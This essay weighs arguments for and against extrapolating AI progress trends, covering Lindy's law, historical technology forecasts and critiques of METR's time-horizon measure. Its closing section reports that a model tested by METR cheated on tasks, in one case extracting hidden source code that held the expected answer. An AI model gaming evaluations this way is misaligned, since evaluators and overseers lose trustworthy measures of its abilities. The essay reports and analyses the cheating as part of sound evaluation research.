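| 2019, the start of the scaling era | 7 years | 22% |
| 2024, the start of the faster pace | About 2 years | 50% |

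Alexander's own wording therefore arguably implies a figure of 50 per cent. This does only limited damage to the case for extrapolation, because the last row concerns a different event, the end of the faster pace. The time horizon could go back to doubling every seven months, or its growth could accelerate again, which would be a change of shape but wouldn't support the sceptics. An extrapolator can consistently believe that the present speed is as likely as not to end within two years and that progress will probably continue after it does. But then the seven-year record can't justify confidence in a forecast that uses the 89-day doubling time.

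### Goodman's problem

Even when people agree on a trend's starting date, they still have to decide which pattern will continue. The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed in 1955 why past data alone can't settle this. He defined "grue" as green if first examined before a certain date, and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue, so "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the evidence equally well. But they imply different colours for emeralds first examined later.

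People can describe a trend in many different ways without inventing any words. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten complained that it's always possible, after the fact, to find some metric, group or period that a straight line fits. METR's chart is famous partly because its line is so straight, and measures with less regular trends don't get the same attention.

Lindy's law gives different forecasts depending on which quantity it is applied to. Ord notes that the same pattern can occur in quantities that build up over time, such as the number of people who have bought an album. If the law is applied to the time horizon itself, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours gives a median forecast that growth will stop at 24 hours, one doubling away. Applied to the trend's age, the law predicts seven more years of growth. At one doubling every seven months, that is 12 doublings, enough to reach tasks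 that would take a person nearly 25 working years. The second forecast is about 2,000 times the first, though neither relies on any knowledge of what drives the trend.

The record fits the law far better when the law is applied to the age of the trend than when it is applied to the horizon. Someone who applied it to the best horizon of 2022, about 30 seconds, would have given a one in 1,440 chance that the horizon would ever reach 12 hours. Someone who applied it to the age of the trend, then about three years, would have put the chance of the trend lasting until February 2026 at a little under one half.

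Goodman's answer was to prefer descriptions that people have already used successfully in many predictions, such as "green" rather than "grue". Constant percentage growth also has a long history, in the prices of many technologies. The time horizon dates only from 2025, so anyone who extrapolates it has to rely on those older cases for support.

### Stocks, walls and shows

Yarrow Bouchard rejected the use of Lindy's law to predict how long trends will last when an opponent cited Alexander's essay. Bouchard wrote that the law is a rule of thumb from some comedians and that Alexander offers no evidence that it's true. Bouchard argued that if trends generally lasted as long again as they already had, an investor could beat the market by buying the 100 stocks that had risen most over the past three years and holding them for another three.

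The opponent answered that buying recent winners does work for a while. That is true for up to about a year, but over three years or more past winners have tended to do worse, so Bouchard is right about the example. Stock prices are an unusual case, though, because investors who expect a company to grow buy its shares at once, which raises the price before the growth arrives. Expecting better AI models next year does not improve today's models in the same way.

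Bouchard's next example is a car that has driven 100 metres towards a wall and is now 10 metres from it. Nobody would expect it to go another 100 metres. Caves (2000) had already made the same point in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, using the example of a prisoner who knows that poison gas will fill the room when a timer reaches 30 minutes. When the timer reads 20, Gott's rule gives a two-thirds chance of at least ten more minutes, although the prisoner knows that exactly ten remain.

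Alexander can accept both examples, because he offers the default only to people who know of no limit that would stop the trend. But few forecasters know so little. For Anthropic's revenue, the rule gives an even chance of three more years of growth at the same pace, which would produce the $9 trillion that Bouchard calculated for 2029. Bouchard cited a leaked company projection of about $150 billion. Even someone who thinks that projection much too low has good reason to put the chance of $9 trillion far below one half. Anyone who applies the default to a company's revenue ignores evidence about its customers, its competitors and the size of the world economy.

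Bouchard also asked when to take the measurement. Suppose a show runs for 100 days and someone updates the forecast every morning. The rule predicts ten more days on day 10, when 90 remain, and 90 more on day 90, when ten remain. On the closing day it still predicts that the show is halfway through its run. *Bathing Machines and the Lindy Effect* treats how often the forecast is updated as part of the same problem and works through yearly forecasts for bathing machines, the wheeled huts that once carried bathers into the sea.

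A median forecast should produce these errors, because it will be too short in the first half of the run and too long in the second. Bouchard is right that a forecaster who always measures on opening night will nearly always be wrong, as in Gott's wedding example. The objection applies most strongly to people who choose when to measure to suit their case. It also shows that the rule can never give warning that a trend is about to end, so a forecaster who relies on it alone will be most confident in the trend just before it stops.

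### If AGI needs a new paradigm

Some sceptics accept that present methods will keep improving but think they can't lead to AGI, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. They think AGI requires a new paradigm, a fundamentally different kind of system from large language models (LLMs), and is therefore too remote to worry about. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander answered them by applying Lindy's law to the gap between discoveries.

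The transformer, the design behind today's language models, appeared nine years ago, in 2017, so he gives a median of nine more years until something equally revolutionary. He dates modern deep learning, the broader method of training many-layered networks, from 2010, which gives a median of 16 years. The 25th percentiles are about three and five years. He argues that even a sceptic who insists that AGI needs a discovery of that size should therefore allow a 25 per cent chance that the discovery comes within three to five years. Many people who believe in language models expect AGI about that soon.

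He anticipates two objections. The next discovery might take longer if the easy ones have already been made, but he expects the rapidly growing number of researchers to make up for that. And although five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, he thinks developers spent most of that time building up computing power, which a new method could now use straight away.

The argument is a good reply to the claim that AGI is too remote to worry about, but much weaker evidence that AGI is close. By the same figures, the median dates for the next such discovery are 2035 and 2042, and there is a 75 per cent chance that it takes longer than three to five years. If only half of all breakthroughs as large as the transformer would be enough for AGI, the chance of getting one that is enough within that time falls from 25 per cent to about 13. Alexander's list of landmarks also has a gap of 43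 years, from the multi-layer perceptron in 1967 to 2010. A forecaster in 1983 would have been 16 years past the last landmark, as Alexander is with deep learning, and would have had to wait another 27 years for the next.

Alexander adds that laboratories have little reason to look for a new paradigm while the old one still works. If scaling stalls, he expects a few months of confusion while they try ideas they already have, and then progress to resume where it left off. Commenters on Astral Codex Ten disagreed about whether the recovery would be that quick. One, drawing on the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, argued that developers can't turn a model that began by imitating human text into one that keeps learning on the job, because a model has to learn that way from the start. Another suspected that the obstacle is mainly commercial, since a company that replaces its model every few months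 gains little from one that learns continuously.

If Byrnes is right, the data centres would carry over to the new paradigm, but much of what developers know about training language models might not. Progress could then restart well below the point where it stopped. Alexander's argument is stronger on how soon a new idea might come than on how soon it would overtake the old one.

### What each side has to supply

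The commenters also disagreed about the burden of proof. One wanted sceptics to explain why progress should stop at today's AI agents. Another, a sceptic, wanted believers to compare their forecasts with the many failed predictions of new technologies and of doom, and to explain why they don't have the same blind spots. These demands are compatible because they concern different claims.

Alexander's default puts the odds that progress will stall within two years at 2 to 7, or about 22 per cent. A sceptic who puts the chance at 25 per cent is close to that default and needs no special argument. A sceptic who is 90 per cent sure is giving odds of 9 to 1, and needs evidence about 32 times as likely to appear if progress will stall by then as if it won't. A worked-out account of which input will run short, and when, might go a good deal of the way, but "all exponentials end" doesn't help because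 it is equally true in both cases.

The default is no kinder to extrapolators who look far ahead. The table takes the seven-year trend and a doubling time of 207 days.

| Doublings needed | Time required | Chance that the trend lasts that long |
|---|---|---|
| 3.8 (from 12 hours to a working month) | 2.2 years | 76% |
| 10 | 5.7 years | 55% |
| 20 | 11.3 years | 38% |

An extrapolator can therefore call the working month likely without explaining why AI improves. But under the default, the trend will probably end before it reaches a result 20 doublings away. To be 90 per cent confident of such a result, the extrapolator needs evidence that is about 15 times as likely if the trend lasts that long as if it doesn't. The trend's age doesn't count as such evidence, because it is already included in the default. The extrapolator has to show what will keep progress going for another 11 years.

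## How past extrapolations and past predictions of a stop turned out

Lindy's law uses only a trend's age. A better default would also draw on how earlier forecasts turned out. Researchers have checked thousands of forecasts of the costs of ordinary technologies, and simple extrapolation does fairly well, at least for existing products and for about a decade ahead. The famous individual cases are more evenly split, and people on both sides of the AI debate tend to quote only the ones that support their view.

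### Systematic tests

Farmer and Lafond collected the cost histories of 53 technologies, from transistors and DNA sequencing to polystyrene and Japanese beer. For each one they used only the data up to a past date to forecast later costs, then compared the forecasts with the actual costs, a method called hindcasting. This is a harder test than fitting a line to the whole record, because the forecaster can't adjust the line to suit the outcome. They repeated the test from every possible starting year, which produced 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years ahead.

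They used the random walk with drift that they prefer to a fitted line:

y_t = y_(t−1) + μ + n_t

Here y is the logarithm of the cost, μ is its average yearly change, and n is that year's random deviation from the average, with standard deviation K. They estimated μ from only the five most recent yearly changes so that even short cost histories would yield many forecasts.

Such a forecast can go wrong in two ways. Surprises accumulate from year to year, and the estimate of μ is itself slightly off. If the estimate comes from m yearly changes, the expected squared error of a forecast τ years ahead is

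K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from the surprises and the second from the error in the slope. The two are equal when the forecast reaches as far ahead as the record goes back, and in longer forecasts the slope error is larger. The table shows the typical error for a technology as erratic as solar modules, for which K is 0.15.

| Years ahead | Typical error with 5 yearly changes | Typical error with 33 yearly changes |
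|---|---|---|
| 5 | Factor of 1.6 | Factor of 1.4 |
| 10 | Factor of 2.3 | Factor of 1.7 |
| 20 | Factor of 4.5 | Factor of 2.3 |

The actual squared errors were about twice as large as this formula gives, because good and bad years tend to come in runs. Farmer and Lafond accounted for the runs with one extra parameter, with the same value for every technology, and the predicted errors then closely matched the actual ones.

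Some of the 53 trends broke during the period. The model does not predict breaks, but the measured forecast errors include those the breaks caused. Farmer and Lafond conclude that breaks are "not so large and so common as to over-ride our ability to forecast". However, they found that progress more than 11 years ahead tended to be slightly slower than forecast, although few of their histories were long enough to test this.

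Their forecast for solar modules is now old enough to check. Modules cost $0.82 a watt in 2013. If the old trend had continued for ten more years, the price would have fallen to about $0.30, or roughly $0.34 in 2020 dollars. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, put the 2023 price at about $0.26. The forecast was about 30 per cent too high, well within the typical error for a ten-year forecast.

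Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, had earlier tested six proposed laws on 62 technologies and found that Moore's law and Wright's law almost tied. A formula that combined the two fitted past data well but forecast so badly that they dropped it from the final ranking. Forecast errors differed about ten times as much between technologies as between laws. So the accuracy of a forecast depends much more on whether the technology has a steady history than on which law the forecaster uses.

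Wright's law came out slightly ahead, but it had an advantage because the hindcasts used actual cumulative production. A real forecaster using the law to predict the cost in a particular year would have to forecast production as well. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, also assumed that future production was known when they tested the law on 51 products.

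### Curves against experts

A good score for extrapolation means more if other forecasting methods do worse. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compared energy experts' cost forecasts for 2019 with those from four simple models based on Moore's or Wright's law. The comparison was possible for six technologies, which *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of the field, lists as nuclear power, onshore wind, offshore wind, solar modules and two kinds of electrolyser (a device that makes hydrogen from water).

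The models' ranges contained the true 2019 cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and the models' central forecasts were usually closer. But in five of the six cases, both methods predicted a higher cost than the real one. Meng and colleagues think policies and market changes across the energy sector made progress faster than past data or expert opinion had suggested.

*Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, an account from the Italian climate research centre CMCC, includes two caveats: no forecast looked more than ten years ahead, and the six technologies are related. One surge of investment in clean energy could explain most of the errors, so the six cases are weaker evidence than six independent ones would be.

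*A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021) reports that reviews of past forecasts often find experts seriously overconfident, with ranges so narrow that the true value falls outside them too often. Experts may also avoid forecasting steep falls for fear of ridicule. The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir told Quartz that they "risk getting laughed out of the room" if they predict an 80 per cent fall in ten years, even though one had already happened in solar.

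### When the parts follow different trends

A forecaster also has to choose what to extrapolate. Baumgärtner and Farmer forecast each part of the cost of renewable electricity separately. The cost of solar modules and the other costs of building a solar plant have each fallen by about 12 per cent a year. Wind turbine costs have fallen by about 4 per cent a year, but the other costs of building a wind farm, such as foundations, installation and permits, haven't fallen in almost three decades.

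If these trends continue, solar electricity will keep getting cheaper, to about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050. Wind will reach about $43 by then and can never go below about $35, because only part of its cost is falling. If a cost has two equal parts and only one falls, by 4 per cent a year, the total falls by 2 per cent in the first year. After 20 years the falling part is less than a quarter of the original total, so the total falls by only about 1.2 per cent a year, and the decline keeps slowing.

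The curve for wind therefore bends even though both parts stay on their own trends. If sceptics can find a part of the process that isn't improving, they can predict a slowdown from data, without guessing at a ceiling. It also shows that forecasters who extend a trend must choose how to do it. *The structure of technological learning* shows the same for Wright's law. Several defensible ways of applying the law to electrolysers gave materially different forecasts, even with the same learning rate.

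### Trends that outlived predictions of their end

Solar power is the favourite example of people who extrapolate trends. In 2009 the International Energy Agency (IEA) expected the world to have 244 gigawatts of solar capacity by 2030, but the world passed that level in 2016. In 2024 alone it added 452 gigawatts (Mueller, Steffen and Schmidt, 2026, *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*).

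Edition after edition of the IEA's *World Energy Outlook* projected that yearly installations would level off, but they kept rising. (Astral Codex Ten attributes the projections to a "World Energy Organization", apparently because the charts carry the initials WEO.) The agency describes its main scenarios as showing where existing policies would lead, so they were not quite forecasts, though many people used them that way. Projections may still be too pessimistic. *Clean technology cost projections* (Vatankhah Ghadim, Haas and colleagues, 2025) collected projections from 114 studies and cites recent findings that many are, especially for solar and batteries.

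Alexander's claim that solar deployment grows at the same rate every year errs in the opposite direction, since installations hardly grew in 2018, after China cut its subsidies. Farmer and Lafond, who predicted module prices well, also extrapolated the growth of solar energy and found that it could supply 20 per cent of the world's energy by 2027. In 2024 it supplied about 7 per cent of the world's electricity and no more than about 3 per cent of its energy, so that extrapolation will miss by a wide margin. Farmer and Lafond had warned that production was more likely than cost to depart from an exponential trend.

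Baumgärtner and Farmer calculate that, at current growth rates, solar and wind would provide all the world's useful energy by about 2036, so installations must slow down before then. Anyone who extrapolated the trend in 2009 was right for the next 15 years, but it will almost certainly not last another 15.

The record on oil is more mixed than either side usually admits. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that American output would peak around 1970 and world output between 1985 and 2000, according to Sandberg and colleagues. The American peak came on time, which made him famous. The world peak did not, and output rose from about 75 million barrels a day in 2000 to more than 95 million in 2024. Forecasters since Hubbert have repeatedly announced an imminent peak, and so far they have all been wrong about the date.

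But anyone who extended the exponential trend in oil production did worse than those who predicted a peak. World output grew by about 7 per cent a year in the decades before 1973. At that rate, it would have risen from 48 million barrels a day in 1970 to about 365 million in 2000, nearly five times the actual figure. Instead, growth slowed sharply after the price shocks of the 1970s and then continued at a much lower rate, which neither group had predicted.

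Whether a forecast seems right also depends on when it is judged. Hubbert's forecast of American oil production looked very successful in 2005, but by 2018 the fracking boom had proved it wrong. In Alexander's example of birth rates, a forecast that looked wrong could come to look right. For years, United Nations forecasters predicted too early that falling birth rates would level off, but Alexander notes that South Korea's may have done so in 2025.

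### Trends that broke or never formed

The world airspeed record rose from about 204 kilometres an hour in 1913 to about 3,332 in 1965, doubling about every 13 years. If the trend had continued, the record in 2026 would be about 88,000 kilometres an hour, more than twice the speed needed to leave the Earth. The actual record is 3,530, set by an American SR-71 spy plane in 1976. Rocket planes launched from other aircraft have gone faster, but they don't count towards this record and haven't restored the trend.

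The rapid rise in processor clock speed, the number of basic steps a processor takes each second, ended more abruptly. Intel's first Pentium ran at 66 megahertz in 1993, and the fastest Pentium 4 reached 3.8 gigahertz in 2004, a doubling roughly every two years. At that pace, a chip would have run at about 3,900 gigahertz by 2024, but Intel's fastest desktop processor that year reached 6.2 gigahertz.

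The cause was the end of Dennard scaling, a regularity that the engineer Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM described in 1974. The power a transistor uses when it switches is proportional to

C × V² × f

where C is its capacitance (how much charge it stores per volt), V the voltage and f the frequency. Suppose engineers shrink every dimension to 0.7 of its former length. Capacitance and voltage also fall to 0.7, and the frequency can rise by a factor of about 1.4. Each transistor then uses half as much power. Since twice as many fit in the same area, the chip gets faster without getting hotter.

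In the early 2000s engineers could no longer lower the voltage much, because very small transistors leak current. If the voltage stays fixed, shrinking a transistor doesn't reduce its power, so the heat from a given area doubles with every generation. Intel gave up on a 4-gigahertz Pentium 4 in 2004. Engineers who followed the voltage could see this coming, but forecasters had almost no warning if they looked only at clock speeds. This illustrates the sceptics' argument that a trend lasts only as long as the conditions behind it.

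Nuclear power did not follow the trend its supporters expected. In the early 1970s the US Atomic Energy Commission foresaw about 1,000 American reactors by 2000, but the country had 104. Costs rose instead of falling. Farmer and Lafond note that for several decades expert forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by roughly a factor of three. They also mention the Hinkley Point plant in England, which was then due to open in 2023. By 2024 its owner expected it to open no earlier than 2029 and to cost £31 billion to £35 billion in 2015 prices, up from £18 billion when the government approved it. Costs did fall in South Korea, which built the same designs repeatedly.

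Geothermal power has followed a similar path. Mueller and colleagues listed all 514 plants built over 70 years and found cost data for 206. Costs rose by about 20 per cent with each doubling of the world's geothermal capacity, though the uncertainty is wide (about 3 to 41 per cent). To explain the rise, they interviewed 51 experts, who said that developers had used the hottest and shallowest sites first, every site needed its own design, and much of the skill stayed with local drilling crews. An IEA report in 2024, also based on expert opinion, was far more optimistic than this record would suggest, projecting cost falls of up to 80 per cent by 2035.

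These cases suggest one reason solar did so well. A factory makes millions of identical modules and can apply what it learns from one to the next. Builders of nuclear and geothermal plants get few chances to repeat their work. Software is even easier to copy than a solar module, which supports extrapolating AI trends, but AI companies now need data centres, which are large construction projects that depend on local grids and permits.

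### Moore's law, by four measures

People have predicted the end of Moore's law for most of its existence. In the 1980s, many engineers thought chipmakers couldn't use light to print features much smaller than a micrometre. Within about 20 years, chipmakers were printing features less than a tenth of that size. Whether the law has ended since then depends on which measure one uses.

| Measure | Earlier trend | What happened later |
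|---|---|---|
| Transistors on a leading processor | 2,300 in 1971, doubling about every two years | Still on schedule in 2024, with 208 billion |
| Clock speed | Doubled about every two years from 1993 to 2004 | Rose by about 60 per cent in the next 20 years |
| Speed of a single processor core | Grew by about 52 per cent a year from 1986 to 2003 | Grew by less than 4 per cent a year by the late 2010s |
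| Cost per transistor | Fell by about 39 per cent a year in Farmer and Lafond's 38-year series | Has fallen much more slowly since the early 2010s; some industry estimates show no fall |

The first row makes Moore's law look slightly more accurate than it was. The 2024 figure is for Nvidia's Blackwell, an AI processor that joins two large pieces of silicon in one package and costs tens of thousands of dollars. Gordon Moore also slowed his forecast in 1975, so the two-year doubling that "held" is the revised version.

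A sceptic who said in 2004 that Moore's law was finished was right about processor speed, but transistor counts kept growing. Programs that had to run one step at a time gained little from the extra transistors. Neural networks, the kind of program behind modern AI, consist largely of calculations that many processors can do at the same time, so AI developers kept benefiting from a trend that had nearly ended for other programmers.

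### The record of AI forecasts

AI forecasters have no equivalent of the cost databases, and most claims about AI lack a date or a clear test. Sceptics and boosters have both been wrong on some of the claims that can be scored.

The sceptics' best-known miss is Gary Marcus's March 2022 essay, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. The title failed badly as a forecast that progress would stall, since METR's time horizons have grown since then. Marcus also argued that larger networks alone wouldn't become reliable, and that developers would have to combine them with older, rule-based methods. That argument has held up better. Models still succeed reliably only on tasks much shorter than their 50% horizon, and Marcus counts their use of programming tools as the combination he had called for. The Wharton team's S-curve was a clearer failure because it implied a specific ceiling.

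People with no stake in the argument also underestimated AI progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament for subject experts and "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record on earlier questions. The superforecasters put the chance that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading maths contest for school students, by 2025 at 2.3 per cent, and the AI experts put it at 8.6 per cent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

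Across four such AI benchmarks, the superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7 per cent to what happened, and the experts 24.6 per cent. FRI said in 2026 that the median expert on a newer panel still seemed to be substantially underestimating progress on benchmarks. But in the earlier tournament it found little connection between forecasters' accuracy on short-term questions and how much danger they expected from AI.

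Boosters have mostly been wrong about how technology would affect people's work. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, wrote that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because computers would be better at the job within five years. Radiologists are still in short supply. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months. Fourteen months later, Anthropic said AI was writing just over 80 per cent of the company's code, and few other companies were as far along.

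Amodei's forecast missed by much less than Simon's. He was off by perhaps a year about a change that many programmers had thought remote, but he set a six-month deadline and his forecast has to be judged by it. Schrittwieser's dated predictions from the same year did better.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three co-authors published in April 2025, has AI matching the best human programmers by March 2027 and superintelligence following within the year. Unusually, Kokotajlo and Lifland graded the scenario themselves. In early 2026 they judged that measurable progress during 2025 had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, while most of its descriptive predictions were on schedule. At that rate, the 23 months from publication to superhuman programming become 35, which moves the date to about March 2028. People who grade their own work are tempted to be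 generous, so it counts in their favour that they found their scenario too fast, though its most dramatic part remains untested.

Forecasts on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, have moved both earlier and later. One question is when a single AI system will be "weakly general", meaning that it can pass a demanding conversation test, do well on a language test and a school mathematics exam, and quickly learn an old video game. At the start of 2022, the median forecast was the early 2040s. By 2024 it was about 2026, and in July 2026 it was August 2028. The median forecast for the site's harder question on general AI, which also requires a robot to assemble a model car, was then October 2032.

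Sceptics can point out that in 2024 forecasters expected "weakly general" AI in about two years, and that in 2026 they still did. Extrapolators can answer that even the later date is more than a decade earlier than the one forecasters gave at the start of 2022. The wording of the forecasting question weakens the evidence for both sides, because a system might have the required abilities for some time before anyone ran that particular set of tests on it. Part of the delay may therefore have nothing to do with AI.

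### Which trends people keep records of

All these scores depend on which cases were included. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs showed no statistically significant improvement, including nuclear electricity, crude oil, gas pipelines and American corn. They wanted to study technologies that were improving, and they list the ones they left out. But they applied this filter to each technology's whole history, including the years they later treated as the unknown future. The filter could therefore have excluded a product that became cheaper for ten years and then more expensive for ten, which is exactly the kind of case a sceptic would want the test to include.

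Failed products are also less likely to leave a record. Nagy and colleagues included whatever data they could find for products with at least ten unbroken years of price and production figures. Companies rarely publish ten years of figures for something that nobody bought. Suppose the costs of 100 new products fall rapidly at first, but half the products fail within a few years and drop out of the statistics, while 45 of the other 50 stay on trend. Anyone who studies only the surviving records will find that 90 per cent of the trends continued, when the true figure is 45 per cent.

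Poor data can even reverse the direction of a trend. In Farmer and Lafond's database, the cost of geothermal electricity falls by about 5 per cent a year over 26 years, and the series easily passes their filter. Mueller and colleagues, with far more complete records, found that geothermal plants became more expensive as the world built more of them. Both findings could be correct, because the first concerns the cost of electricity and the second the cost of construction. But a forecast of the cost of a new plant based on the first series would have been badly wrong. Mueller and colleagues add that solar is the only power technology whose costs clearly fall with experience in every study they compare, which makes it a poor choice as the typical case.

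The same bias affects arguments from anecdote. Alexander's hall of fame contains only people who predicted a bend too early. A sceptic could compile a list of failed extrapolations instead, such as those for airspeed, clock speeds and the forecast 1,000 American reactors. Neither list shows how often trends continue, because the cases were chosen after their outcomes were known.

Every series in the cost databases also starts only after someone has made and sold the product, and this limit matters more for AI. The databases can help to forecast the price of a transistor, but nobody could have used the price of vacuum tubes to predict when the transistor would be invented. The prediction that AI will soon handle longer programming tasks resembles the forecasts that Farmer and Lafond tested, because it extends something AI can already do. The databases contain no comparable case for the prediction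 that AI will take over research altogether, because that has never happened.

Nuclear fusion improved exponentially for decades, then stalled before anyone had built a power station. Physicists judge a fusion experiment by its triple product, which combines the density and temperature of the fuel with how long the machine confines its heat. From the late 1960s to the 1990s, the best result doubled about every 1.8 years, slightly faster than the number of transistors on a chip, and improved at least ten-thousandfold in all. Progress then stalled for about two decades because the next step required ITER, an international reactor in France that costs more than $20 billion and isn't due to begin research until 2034.

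## Whether the AI curves measure the ability in dispute

Physicists improved fusion's triple product at least ten-thousandfold, yet nobody has bought electricity from a fusion plant. Their measurements were right, but a power station also needed things that the triple product didn't track. Sceptics suspect the same weakness in METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes half the time.

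If correct, some of their criticisms would lower every point on METR's chart without changing the trend's rate of growth, and others would slow that growth. The most serious would leave the chart unchanged but mean that it isn't good evidence of how well AI can do paid work or AI research.

### Who the humans were

Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph* focuses on the times people took to complete the tasks. METR recruited most of these people through its employees' professional networks, and the original study used only about three successful attempts per task. METR paid participants $50 to $100 an hour, plus bonuses. Only the fastest person on each task earned the speed bonus, so Witkin thinks most participants would have made more money by working slowly.

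They also knew little about the tasks beforehand. METR watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that people spent over a quarter of their time looking up or recalling background information. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, reading the instructions and working out how to submit an answer often took 25 to 75 per cent of the time. On some jobs from METR's own code, the engineers who maintained that code finished 5 to 18 times faster than the people METR had hired.

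METR accepts much of this. In its guide to the chart, it advises readers to think of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new employee or a freelancer. In a note on the measure's limitations (METR, January 2026), one of the original paper's main authors adds that some choices made the recorded times shorter. For example, METR excluded failed attempts because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's length. If it had taken a failure after five hours as a sign that the task takes more than five hours, the recorded times would have been longer.

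Suppose every human completion time is ten times too long. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon then falls from 12 hours to 72 minutes, a loss of 3.3 doublings. At one doubling every 4.7 months, any forecast based on the chart comes true about 16 months later than predicted. The slope doesn't change, which is why METR's defenders say the exact level hardly matters.

Witkin replies that the errors probably aren't uniform. An expert can't save much time on a task that takes anyone a minute, but might finish a supposedly ten-hour task in one hour. METR's horizons rose 180-fold in the 35 months from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6. If METR overstated human times on the shorter tasks by a factor of 5 and on the longer ones by 18, the true rise was 50-fold, and the doubling time was 6.2 months instead of 4.7. So Witkin is right that bad human times could distort the slope, but even this large error leaves a fast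 exponential trend. It would more seriously weaken the claim that progress has recently accelerated. METR's Tom Cunningham has made a similar point, because most of the longest tasks have only estimated times.

Witkin also found that about two-thirds of the task families he could check had public tasks or public solutions, which models might have seen in training. When METR later recalculated the 50% horizons using only private tasks, most models' results changed by no more than 5 to 10 per cent, although Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40 per cent. Memorised answers therefore seem unlikely to explain the trend.

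### Which tasks METR chose

In their essay *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis praise the care METR took over its tasks. One of them, a program that matches payments across time zones and currencies, took experts nearly 24 hours. But they object to using human time to measure difficulty. The time people take to count the words in a passage, for example, depends mostly on its length, yet a computer program can count the words in a long passage perfectly. They argue that METR could have chosen one reasonable set of questions on which GPT-4's horizon was 30 seconds and another on which it was 20 minutes.

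METR's own results support them on how long the horizons are. Horizons in mathematics are similar to those in software, but those for operating a computer by looking at the screen are 40 to 100 times shorter. The January note puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. The note also mentions SWE-Lancer, OpenAI's test based on paid programming jobs, where the price of a job didn't predict whether a model could do it. The note's author writes that he still doesn't know why.

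The chart therefore can't show a general level of AI ability, and anyone extrapolating from it has to assume that AI improves at similar rates on different kinds of task. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compares software with other areas, including self-driving and computer use, and reports similar exponential trends at different levels. METR also warns that much of the data is less robust than METR's own. Witkin, in a comment published by Transformer, objects that annotators had guessed many of the task lengths.

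Other groups have tried METR's method on new tasks. In the discussion below *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* (Schubert, 2026), one participant cited several of these studies, which found a doubling about every four months. Yarrow Bouchard replied that anyone who copies METR's method also copies its faults. Bouchard noted that one study, from MIT's FutureTech group, gave full marks for work that was merely above average and put all the necessary information in the prompt. But the new studies used different tasks and different people, which answers the complaint that the trend comes from METR's acquaintances. They don't show that AI improves as quickly on work that hasn't been prepared for it.

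Each point on the curve also depends on only a few tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks were between one and four hours long, the range in which the best models improved during 2025. A developer who trained a model on similar tasks could raise its horizon a good deal. This makes comparisons between individual models unreliable, but a few lucky results can't easily produce a trend that runs from seconds to hours.

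### How far one model's horizon can move

Marcus's main complaint about the later chart is the 50 per cent success rate. METR also publishes horizons at 80 per cent, and the difference is large. For GPT-5, tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes from METR's original report. METR's fitted curve gives a horizon for any success rate p:

horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

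where h is the 50% horizon and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The two published values imply a β of about 0.8, which gives the last two rows of the table.

| Required success rate | GPT-5's horizon |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| 80% | 25 minutes |
| 90% | about 9 minutes |
| 99% | about 30 seconds |

The last value is only an illustration. METR says that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, with almost no mistakes in the scoring. Even a model that never failed would appear to have a 99% horizon of zero if 2% of the tasks were broken.

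If β stays the same, requiring a higher success rate lowers the trend line without changing its slope. GPT-5's 80% horizon is about 2.5 doublings below its 50% horizon, which is a year of progress at recent rates. Marcus is therefore right that the usual chart makes AI look much more dependable than it is, but the stricter measure has also risen exponentially on METR's tasks.

How reliable an AI needs to be depends on how hard its work is to check. Suppose a programmer gives a job to an AI, checks the result and redoes the job if the AI has failed. If checking takes a tenth as long as doing the job, a 50 per cent success rate saves 40 per cent of the programmer's time. If checking takes six-tenths as long, the programmer would be better off without the AI. For work where mistakes are serious and hard to spot, METR's author thinks that a success rate below 98 per cent may be useless.

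The scoring method can matter even more. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and caught it cheating more often than any public model it had tested in the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
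| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | more than 270 hours | none given |

The highest value is at least 24 times the lowest. That is 4.6 doublings, or nearly two years of progress at 4.7 months per doubling. METR doesn't regard any of these values as a robust measurement. An employer who wants working software should count cheating as failure. But there is no good estimate of what the model could do without cheating, because it might have been able to solve some of the tasks on which it cheated. METR judged from other tests that the model wasn't far ahead of its rivals.

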